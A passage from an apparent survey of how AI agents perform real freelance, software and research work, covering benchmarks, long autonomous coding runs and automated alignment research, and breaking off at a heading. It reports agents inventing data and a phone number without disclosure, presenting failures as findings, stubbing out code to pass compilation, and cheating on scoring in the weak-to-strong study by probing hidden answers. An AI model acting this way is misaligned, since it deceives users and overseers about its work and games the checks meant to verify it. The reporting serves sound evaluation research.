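A time horizon has no sensible value unless success falls as projects get longer. If success barely changes with length, the steepness β in METR's curve is close to zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and an agent passes 15.8% of projects that take people 11.5 hours. The 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is then about two thousandths of a second. If success rises with length, β is negative, and *T*₅₀ becomes the length *above* which the agent usually succeeds. In both cases, *T*₅₀ no longer describes how much work the agent can handle.

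The Center's explanation is that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty across such different kinds of work. A skilled musician can transcribe a short recording quickly, and anyone can try out a simple game, but the agents couldn't do either. Digital art and programming can take people many hours but current models only minutes. Much of a person's time on a project goes into actions that software performs instantly, so a long project doesn't necessarily give an agent more opportunities to fail.

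The success rate can fall with project length within each kind of work even if it stays flat across the whole Index. In a hypothetical example, agents complete 40% of five-hour programming projects and 20% of 20-hour ones, but 10% of five-hour architecture projects and none of the 20-hour ones. If most short projects are architecture and most long ones are programming, longer projects will appear easier overall, although length makes both kinds harder. Fable 5's 38 successes are too few to test this properly within 23 categories. The freelancers also reported their own times, often for past work, and random errors in those times would make any real fall look smaller.

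OSWorld 2.0 gives some support to this interpretation. Agents did worse on its longer workflows, although these too are mostly outside software engineering. The workflows are more alike than a ring design and a sound effect are, because much of their length comes from extra forms, messages and files to keep track of. Time horizons may therefore still work for one fairly uniform kind of office work, but they don't work for a mixed collection of jobs. A company that gives agents only its shortest design jobs has no reason to expect better results.

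### Turning visual work into code

Agents struggle with visual projects partly because of how they do them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings of freelancers and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three qualified people and four agents attempted each task. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the OpenHands scaffold running either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Software divided the 112 recordings into steps, such as "clean the data" or "make the slides", and a model matched the human steps with the agents', with manual corrections.

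People and agents shared 83% of their steps and did them in nearly the same order, but they used different tools. People moved between spreadsheets, slide editors and design programs, while agents used code or commands 93.8% of the time, even for design. When asked for a company web page, one agent drew it with a Python image library, another wrote the page's code, and ChatGPT Agent called an image generator.

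Code is an efficient way to change a thousand spreadsheet rows, but in visual work it removes a check that people get without trying. A designer who moves a heading sees immediately whether it now covers the photograph. An agent that changes the heading's coordinates in code doesn't know unless it renders the page, looks at the image and interprets it correctly. This difference in feedback would explain why the same visual task can be routine for a person and hard for an agent.

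The agents did worse where a person would normally look at the work. Freelancers chose fonts and colours with more care, and two of the three who made the web page adapted it for phones and tablets, while all the agents' pages suited only a laptop. The agents also had trouble producing Word and PowerPoint files, because they worked in formats that are easier to write as code and then had to convert the results.

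Some agents hid what they couldn't do. One that was asked to enter amounts from photographed bills into a spreadsheet couldn't read the photographs, so it invented plausible amounts and didn't mention this when it delivered the file. Another couldn't extract figures from the user's company reports, so it searched the web for other copies. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may encourage agents to invent data by rewarding them for producing a file without checking its contents. GPT-5.5's bathroom image looks like a later case of the same problem.

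The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', as measured by programs that checked intermediate and final results. On tasks where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time. A task cost $24.79 on average with a freelancer, compared with $2.39 for OpenHands with Claude and $0.94 for OpenHands with GPT-4o. These prices are per attempt and exclude the cost of checking for errors, such as invented numbers in spreadsheets that look finished.

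Dividing the work between a person and an agent sometimes helped. Manus failed one data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. Freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI tools were 17.7% slower than those who used none, mainly because they had to check and repair the results. That figure comes from only about three recordings, since freelancers used AI tools in about a dozen and handed over the whole task in a quarter of those.

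### Why agents score higher on GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval also asks people to compare a model's work with a professional's, but models do far better on it. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described models as close to human parity on GDPval, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of the projects. In GDPval, experts in the field see two pieces of work without knowing which one a model produced and say which they prefer. Two equally good professionals would each win about half of these comparisons, so a GDPval score near 50% is about the human level, whereas a second freelancer would probably score well above 50% on the Remote Labor Index.

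GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also test different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. Similar tasks, such as report writing and data collection, were among the few that agents completed successfully on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's long requests also leave fewer decisions to the agent than shorter ones would, and its deliverables are smaller. Freelance projects on the Index take people more than twice as long on average as tasks in comparable earlier tests, and often require 3D models, videos or sets of files that must be consistent with one another.

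Preferring a piece of work is also different from accepting it. An expert may well prefer a model's market report because it is clearer than a professional's, even if it gives one price from the wrong year, but a client who needs that price can't use the report. Judging by preference can also work against the model, because a usable report loses to one that is slightly better. Preference is therefore not always the easier standard, and the kind and size of the work may explain more of the gap. Blinding may also explain some of it. Judges on the Remote Labor Index know which work is the freelancer's because they use it as the reference, and this could make them stricter with the agent.

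Scores from human and automated judges are not interchangeable on either test. OpenAI found that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center's automated judge gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 more than twice the scores that human judges gave them. All the rates from the Center and Scale Labs given here come from human judges.

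### Work for one employer

Epoch AI has tested models on work its employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and applied the standards it uses for staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

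The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphics but still produced an overcrowded chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the tested models' output so severely that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The experiment ran and produced numbers, so only someone who asked why the runs had failed would have caught the error.

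Newer models didn't change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch drops tasks from its test once models can do them, so this result can be consistent with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

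## Large software projects built in long autonomous runs

In the first half of 2026, engineers at several companies gave agents software projects that would normally take a team months, and let them work for days or weeks. Agents wrote a web browser, a C compiler and a replacement for a popular web framework, and translated half a million lines of code into another programming language. Each project happened only once, so the results don't show how often agents succeed, and the main accounts come from people whose employers stood to benefit from a good result. The code is public, though, and outsiders have found faults in it that the builders missed.

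### A web browser

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, attempted the most ambitious of these projects in January. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents spent close to a week trying to build a browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin explained that people can't steer the agents once a run has begun and can only stop it.

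Most of the preparation went into getting the agents to work together. At first they all had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. When Lin removed the locks, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. The version that worked had planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

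Lin also gave the agents the official specifications of the web's main standards and had them compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. He let them submit code with small errors, because requiring every change to be perfect would have made them wait for one another again. Other agents usually fixed the errors within a few changes, so the number of errors stayed roughly stable.

The browser could open Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub, though slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because one agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it. The agents also used an existing library for laying out pages, although the aim was to build the browser from scratch. Lin had never specified which parts they had to write themselves. Kapoor and colleagues report that some people who tried the code found that it froze on its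 welcome page.

Lin says the agents used trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but doesn't give a cost. The C compiler used roughly two billion tokens and cost about $20,000.

### A C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In February, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new C compiler. He writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that it had to depend on no other software, be compatible with the established compiler GCC, and be able to compile Linux. He specified a few features of the design but not how to build them.

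The agents had no internet access. Each one ran in a loop that started a new session as soon as the last one ended. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes for later sessions. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they had produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He collected existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that tried to compile real programs, and added tests for kinds of mistakes he saw the agents making. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks that blocked such changes. He left the compiler itself to the agents, but the tests and checks count as interventions because they gave the agents information they lacked.

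Carlini made the most important addition when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test. The kernel was effectively a single test, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then had most of the kernel's files compiled with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the fault involved one of those files, and the agent could narrow the search by giving some of them back to GCC. This replaced one long test with many short ones, so the agents could work in parallel again.

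The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three processor families, compiles several large databases and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It can't yet replace an ordinary compiler. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Its tools for assembling the final program were still faulty, and on one of the processor families it relies on GCC for a piece of start-up code, because its own version was about twice the permitted size. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, and new features and repairs frequently broke parts that had worked.

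### A replacement for Next.js

Next.js is a widely used framework for building websites. Its output is awkward to run on the servers of companies such as Cloudflare, so in February Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, used Claude to write a substitute called vinext. An earlier attempt at Cloudflare had failed. This one took less than a week, more than 800 sessions and about $1,100. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that vinext covered 94% of the features that Next.js offers programmers and that one government website was already using it.

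This project was much less autonomous than the browser project. Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then defined one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and its tests, and if a test failed, it received the error message and tried again. Other agents reviewed the changes. Faulkner set the priorities, made the architectural decisions and regularly corrected Claude when it confidently built something that didn't behave like Next.js. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* reports that Cloudflare's chief technology officer said no human hands had been on the keyboard, which may be nearly true if it refers only to the typing.

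Faulkner credits the result to clear and abundant documentation, thousands of existing tests for Next.js, a good build tool to start from and a sufficiently capable model. He thinks the project would have gone much worse if any one of these had been missing.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. It had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and many of its bugs came from mistakes in doing so. Rust does much of this work automatically and rejects many of the remaining mistakes. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised a translation into Rust using an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It took 11 days and about $165,000 of model use. Sumner, whose project is owned by Anthropic, described the work that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

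Sumner estimates that porting Bun from Zig to Rust would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He first spent three hours with Claude deciding how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each agent's code, with instructions to assume that it was wrong.

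Up to 64 agents worked at once, and Sumner watched them for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the main run, they began to interfere with one another's unsaved changes, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. Later he asked them to make all the code compile, and some cheated by replacing the functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. He stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions. He preferred to correct the process rather than repair the code himself.

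Bun's existing tests, about 60,000 of them, were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. Sumner checked that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and merged the translation once it passed all of them on every supported system. Even so, users and developers found 19 new faults, all since fixed. One came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

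The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. So this project, unlike the browser or the compiler, produced software that many people rely on.

Cursor has tried a similar job on its own product, replacing the framework behind its interface. The run took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. Lin reports that the result passed Cursor's automatic checks but still needed careful review.

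### MirrorCode

These projects are hard to compare because they differ in size, model and amount of human help. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, uses more uniform tasks of the same kind. An agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code or getting human help. The 25 programs include compression tools, cryptography software and programming-language interpreters. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests.

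Claude Opus 4.7, the best model at the launch in June, scored 56%. According to *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool. Every model failed on the most complex programs. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Stronger models have come out since, so the launch scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

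Opus 4.7's best-known success is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At $50 an hour, the least METR pays people who attempt its tasks, that would cost $4,000 to $34,000, far more than the agent even at the low end.

The original programs are public, so the models may have seen their source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models recreated several programs they didn't seem to have memorised, and failed at others they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, but it may have helped. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a reply from METR's side says that models seem to have been solving part of MirrorCode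 while it was still under development, and that its tasks turned out to be less like those already in METR's suite.

### An app in the App Store

Writing the code is only part of releasing software. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could handle the rest by asking one to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

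The researchers spent about eight hours and $50 on the set-up, and did two practice runs that stopped before contacting Apple. They told the agent that it was taking part in a test and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. They also told it that it could freely ask for help with obstacles such as anti-robot checks, because they feared it might otherwise not ask when it should.

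In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy online, fill out Apple's forms and submit everything for review. It then waited ten days for approval. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial doesn't show how the agent would have dealt with a rejection.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, the agent cut its spending from $35 an hour to $3 by handing the checks to smaller helper agents and keeping shorter notes. Ten days at the original rate would have cost about $8,400.

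People intervened five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, when it couldn't find login details they had already given it. The other four were due to Apple's requirements or faults in the set-up. For example, Apple blocks software from approving certain security prompts, and someone had to restart the scaffold after a crash.

When Apple asked for a contact telephone number, the agent made another mistake by inventing one instead of asking for the real one. Kapoor and colleagues found this only when they went through the logs later. They suggest the agent may have used a fictional number because it knew it was in a test. The published app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its store screenshots has obvious formatting errors.

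The agent came very close to completing the task end to end but, strictly speaking, did not succeed. The researchers warned Apple a month before publishing because the same method could fill the store with thousands of low-quality apps. The invented number and faulty screenshot show that Apple's approval, which was the agent's goal, is a weak sign of quality.

### How much earlier work had specified

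In most of these projects, people had already defined the right result in detail. The table lists what the agents could compare their work with and what people did while the agents worked.

| Project | Duration | Model cost | Existing guide to the right result | Human part during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | About a week | Not given | Web standards, reference images | None |
| C compiler | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Test suites, GCC | Added tests and checks |
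| Next.js replacement | Under a week | About $1,100 | Documentation, thousands of tests | Chose tasks, corrected mistakes |
| Bun translation | 11 days | About $165,000 | Original code, about 60,000 tests | Watched agents, changed their instructions |
| gotree (MirrorCode) | 14 hours | $251 | Original program's behaviour | None |
| App Store app | 45 minutes, then ten days' wait | About $1,000 | None | Five interventions, one avoidable |

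The projects with the most complete guides produced the most usable software. Bun had its own source code and a huge test suite, and it is in everyday use. The browser had written standards and pictures but no comparable test suite, and it was far from finished. This fits the idea that agents need a way to check their work, but the comparison is unfair because a browser is an enormous project and Cursor's models were older than the one Sumner used.

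Carlini's difficulty with the kernel is better evidence, because the model and the project stayed the same while the check changed. Sixteen agents made little progress when their only test was whether the whole kernel worked, and made more once GCC let them test a few files at a time. The new check also let them work on separate bugs, so part of the gain came from dividing the work rather than from clearer feedback. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives similar evidence, since its strongest agents did best when they had examples of the correct output.

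Agents can fail even when they have a good way to check their work. Every program in MirrorCode comes with an exact standard of correctness, and agents still fail on the most complex ones. Carlini also gave the compiler project to earlier models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

It is harder to say whether agents can succeed without such a guide, because few people have tried. The App Store app had no model to copy, but it was a small app of a familiar kind. Kapoor and colleagues also mention a 35,000-line design tool that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex built from scratch in 25 hours. In its account, OpenAI praises the agent's planning but says little about how good the tool is. Engineers probably also prefer to try long runs on projects that already have tests, and to publish the ones that go well, so the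 pattern may partly reflect what people choose to attempt.

The low prices in the table exclude most of the cost of creating the software. Cloudflare paid $1,100 to reproduce behaviour that the developers of Next.js had spent years designing, documenting and testing. Someone with an idea for a new framework would have to do much of that work first, or let the agent decide how the framework should behave and then judge those decisions.

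### Security and maintenance

The guides also had gaps, and many of the faults were in areas they didn't cover. Within days of the vinext announcement, security researchers at Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, but the security firm Hacktron found others. In Hacktron's *vinext* (2026), an AI scanner reported 45 possible problems, and a person confirmed 24 of them after removing false alarms and minor issues. Cloudflare has since fixed the vulnerabilities Hacktron reported.

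In the worst cases, one visitor to a website could receive another visitor's private data. The tests did not reveal this because they sent one request at a time, and the fault appeared only when several people used the site at once. Another fault came from the absence of a safety rule that Next.js follows but doesn't document. Its developers had added the rule after problems in real use, but it wasn't in the tests that Cloudflare copied. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, argues that such knowledge was never part of any specification. An agent that works from documentation and tests can reproduce nearly everything a framework is supposed to do but still omit protections that its developers learned to add.

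Hacktron sells the kind of scanner it used, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. It also concedes that first versions written by people are just as fragile. But with agents, a company can now release a large, untested first version after a week instead of a year, and security review doesn't speed up to match.

Critics complained that the browser and the compiler were unreliable and hard to maintain. Kapoor and colleagues think much of this dispute arose because the original announcements were unclear about what the projects were meant to measure. Lin wanted to study how large groups of agents work together and never intended anyone to use the browser. Carlini wanted to find the limit of what the model could do. Both projects succeeded in those aims, and missing features are a weak objection to them.

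But maintainability matters even to Carlini's question. His agents' additions and repairs eventually began to break other things frequently, so the code had become hard for the agents themselves to maintain. Lin, by contrast, reports that new agents could still understand the browser's code and make progress after a million lines. Neither Carlini nor Lin measured maintainability, and the projects lasted only weeks. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the C compiler's code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that AI automates the writing of code, which makes a project's design and long-term care more important.

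The criticism applies more directly to vinext and Bun, because people use them. Faulkner called vinext experimental and advised caution, but he also called it a "drop-in replacement" and announced that a customer already had it in production. Someone who read only those last two claims might have put private data at risk by using it.

Sumner planned for maintenance from the start by having the agents follow the old code almost line by line, even where this made for awkward Rust, so that engineers who knew the Zig version could find their way around the new one. Rust's main safety checks still don't fully apply to about 4% of the code, and his team intends to reduce that share. Sumner read much of the new code himself but couldn't read all million added lines, so he relied on the tests and the reviewing agents for the rest. Since the merge, Bun has gone through 11 rounds of automated security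 review. A program also continuously feeds unusual input to Bun's parsers and sends any bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for a person to review.

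## Research and mathematics pursued from an open question

When research starts from an open question, the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, rather than improve a given number such as the time it takes to train a model. In 2026 agents beat human baselines at improving such numbers. In the most detailed trial that gave them open questions, they did all the engineering and wrote two papers, both of which experts rejected.

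### Improving a fixed score

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent can change anything in one file, including the model's design and the way it learns. A second file, which the agent must not change, measures how well the trained model predicts text. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file. Each training run lasts five minutes.

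Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, but this hardly mattered because each one was short and the score showed at once whether it had worked. If each experiment had taken two days, finding one improvement at the same success rate would have taken about ten weeks. Testing the changes on a larger model also somewhat reduced the risk of keeping ones that had only helped by chance.

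Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older set of methods for tuning models automatically. Those methods mostly choose changes at random or by imitating evolution, whereas Karpathy's agent can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write new code. Both still depend on a score. Karpathy thinks a swarm of agents can improve any measure that is reasonably quick to compute, but much research has no such measure.

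Anthropic applied the idea to a harder problem in April. Weak-to-strong supervision asks how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to label the answers. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered,

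PGR = (*a* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*),

where *a* is the strong model's performance with the new training method, *w* is the weak teacher's performance, and *s* is what the strong model achieves when it trains on the correct answers.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. The paper reports a cost of about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent work.

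Wen and colleagues had already made many of the decisions. They chose the problem, the models, the data and the score, and gave the agents working code for the earlier methods. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and ended with a lower score. But in less formal trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because it stopped them from checking a doubtful assumption with a small test before running a full experiment.

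The score of 0.97 probably overstates what the agents discovered. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so scores on the test data guided their search. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and programming data, but another good method failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough.

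The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and worked out the hidden answer from whether the score rose. On the programming data, agents ran the code they were meant to assess, and so learned whether it worked without help from the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues tried to block these tricks, but the agents found others.

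People in this study had to design a score worth improving as well as propose research directions, and the cheating shows how difficult it was to design the score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, describes only proposing directions as a meaningful human role. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations, a task on which METR later found that no model did useful work.

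### Ten failures and a human baseline

By August, agents no longer seemed to need a suggested direction, at least on problems with a lot of published research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models. These included deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

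Chen and colleagues chose three to five tests for each behaviour. For each test, they calculated how much the new method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, as a share of that gap. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% and the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on only one easy test.

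The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. The top-scoring methods also beat the original models on a test that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains varied a lot. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, but in a set of runs on flattery the full team closed only about a quarter of it.

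For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these problems had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the human researchers closed 20% of the gap. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. It does show that agents benefit from being able to test their ideas, as people with the same equipment would.

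Thirty further runs started from the researchers' ideas and did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. Human ideas may still have mattered, because every agent had read the same published work before it started, and many of the methods were variations on that work. In the runs on flattery, 98% of the agents' proposals followed one known approach. The agents were good at finding which version of an existing idea worked best on a particular model, which is what much applied research involves.

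The agents' methods probably did some damage that the rules did not screen out. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a fall of about ten points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but it is unlikely that all ten are. The agents had no reason to protect instruction-following beyond the level needed to pass, because it was not part of the score they were optimising.

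A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had retrained the same model hoping for a luckier result. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from a cheating attempt. They warn that a more determined agent could be harder to catch.

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce the same behaviours in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. After 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Anthropic's result presumably took far more than 60 hours of work, but its staff had to produce a model for general use, while the agent only had to do well on the audit and pass a few other checks.

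### Two questions without a score

None of these studies tested whether an agent can decide what is worth measuring. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as a conference submission. The agent can't find the paper's answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

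Developers had previously tested open-ended research by sending AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and announce only the successes.

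The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that people can measure and control by adjusting the model's internal weights. The other is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that used a special property of this type of model and sounded only when accuracy actually fell.

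Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw scaffold, had six days and $3,000 of model credit for each question, along with paid access to graphics processors and the open web. The authors had helped set budgets large enough for a serious attempt. The agent could ask a separate copy of the model to review its drafts and use three outside AI reviewing tools.

| Trial | Fixed by people in advance | Left to the agents | Judge |
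|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Data, score, five-minute limit | Changes to one file of code | Program |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Problem, models, data, score, rough directions | Training methods | Program |
| Ten unwanted behaviours | Behaviours, models, tests, training limit | Training methods and data | Programs and automated judges |
| Shadow evaluations | Question, budgets, paper format | Hypotheses, data, experiments, what counts as an answer | Authors of the original papers |

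People intervened three times but gave the agents no research ideas. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw, added a sixth day when the agents were about to finish with papers they had rated below the standard, and asked for a rewrite because the drafts were almost unreadable.

The agents handled the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. This went better than most of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had predicted, as nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The researchers who wrote the original papers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

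The authors still rejected both papers without hesitation. The personality paper received a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers thought that the data and experiments were poorly chosen, that the conclusions didn't follow from them and that the writing hid what the agents had done. But they found a few minor results interesting. For example, the personality agent had trained a model to adopt the style of a badly behaved system without making it behave badly in general.

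### How the papers went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures. The most damaging was poor judgement about how much evidence a good paper needs. The agents tested promising hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned them when the results were weak. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five hours. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so giving up too early left them with their least interesting ones.

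The alarm agent made the same mistake on a larger scale. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The experiments were too small to support that conclusion, since they could well have failed even if such a signal did work.

The agents also responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but had little substance, when they could have redesigned the experiments. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers made later. Its reviews may have encouraged the agents' approach by listing serious faults beside trivial ones, which made it hard to see that the choice of data mattered more than a missing qualification.

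Neither agent started over, as a human researcher might have. The alarm agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a seventh, although it had about 110 hours left. It could have given the question to a fresh copy of itself with no record of the failed attempts. The trial's rules were partly to blame, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. They often checked their remaining time and money but didn't seem to understand how much they could do with what was left. An agent can reread and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but most of the text it learned from describes people, who can't work that fast.

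The fifth failure was forgetting instructions. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and then ignored them, and one never used the paid review it had been given. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread. A program that counts pages can easily catch an agent that forgets the limit after several days, but it is much harder to write one that detects when an agent has given up on a good idea too soon.

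Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether these failures come from a lack of creativity, poor reasoning, or a tendency to get locked into early conclusions. The lack of a score may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's studies. Wen and colleagues wonder whether automated researchers need good taste in ideas or only enough variety. Variety was enough for them because a program could quickly pick the best of many attempts. In a shadow evaluation, the agent has to choose between ideas before it can test them all properly, so poor taste harms the results.

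An AI reviewer might eventually provide the missing score. The reviewers in this trial correctly rejected the drafts, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. To find out, someone would have to give them good papers as well. One of the outside tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

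The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make the papers more attractive. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case because it had instructions to check their work. The agents in Anthropic's studies did cheat. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents writing these papers had no metric to improve, and a well-documented negative result was an acceptable way to finish.

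### A second model and the limits of the trial

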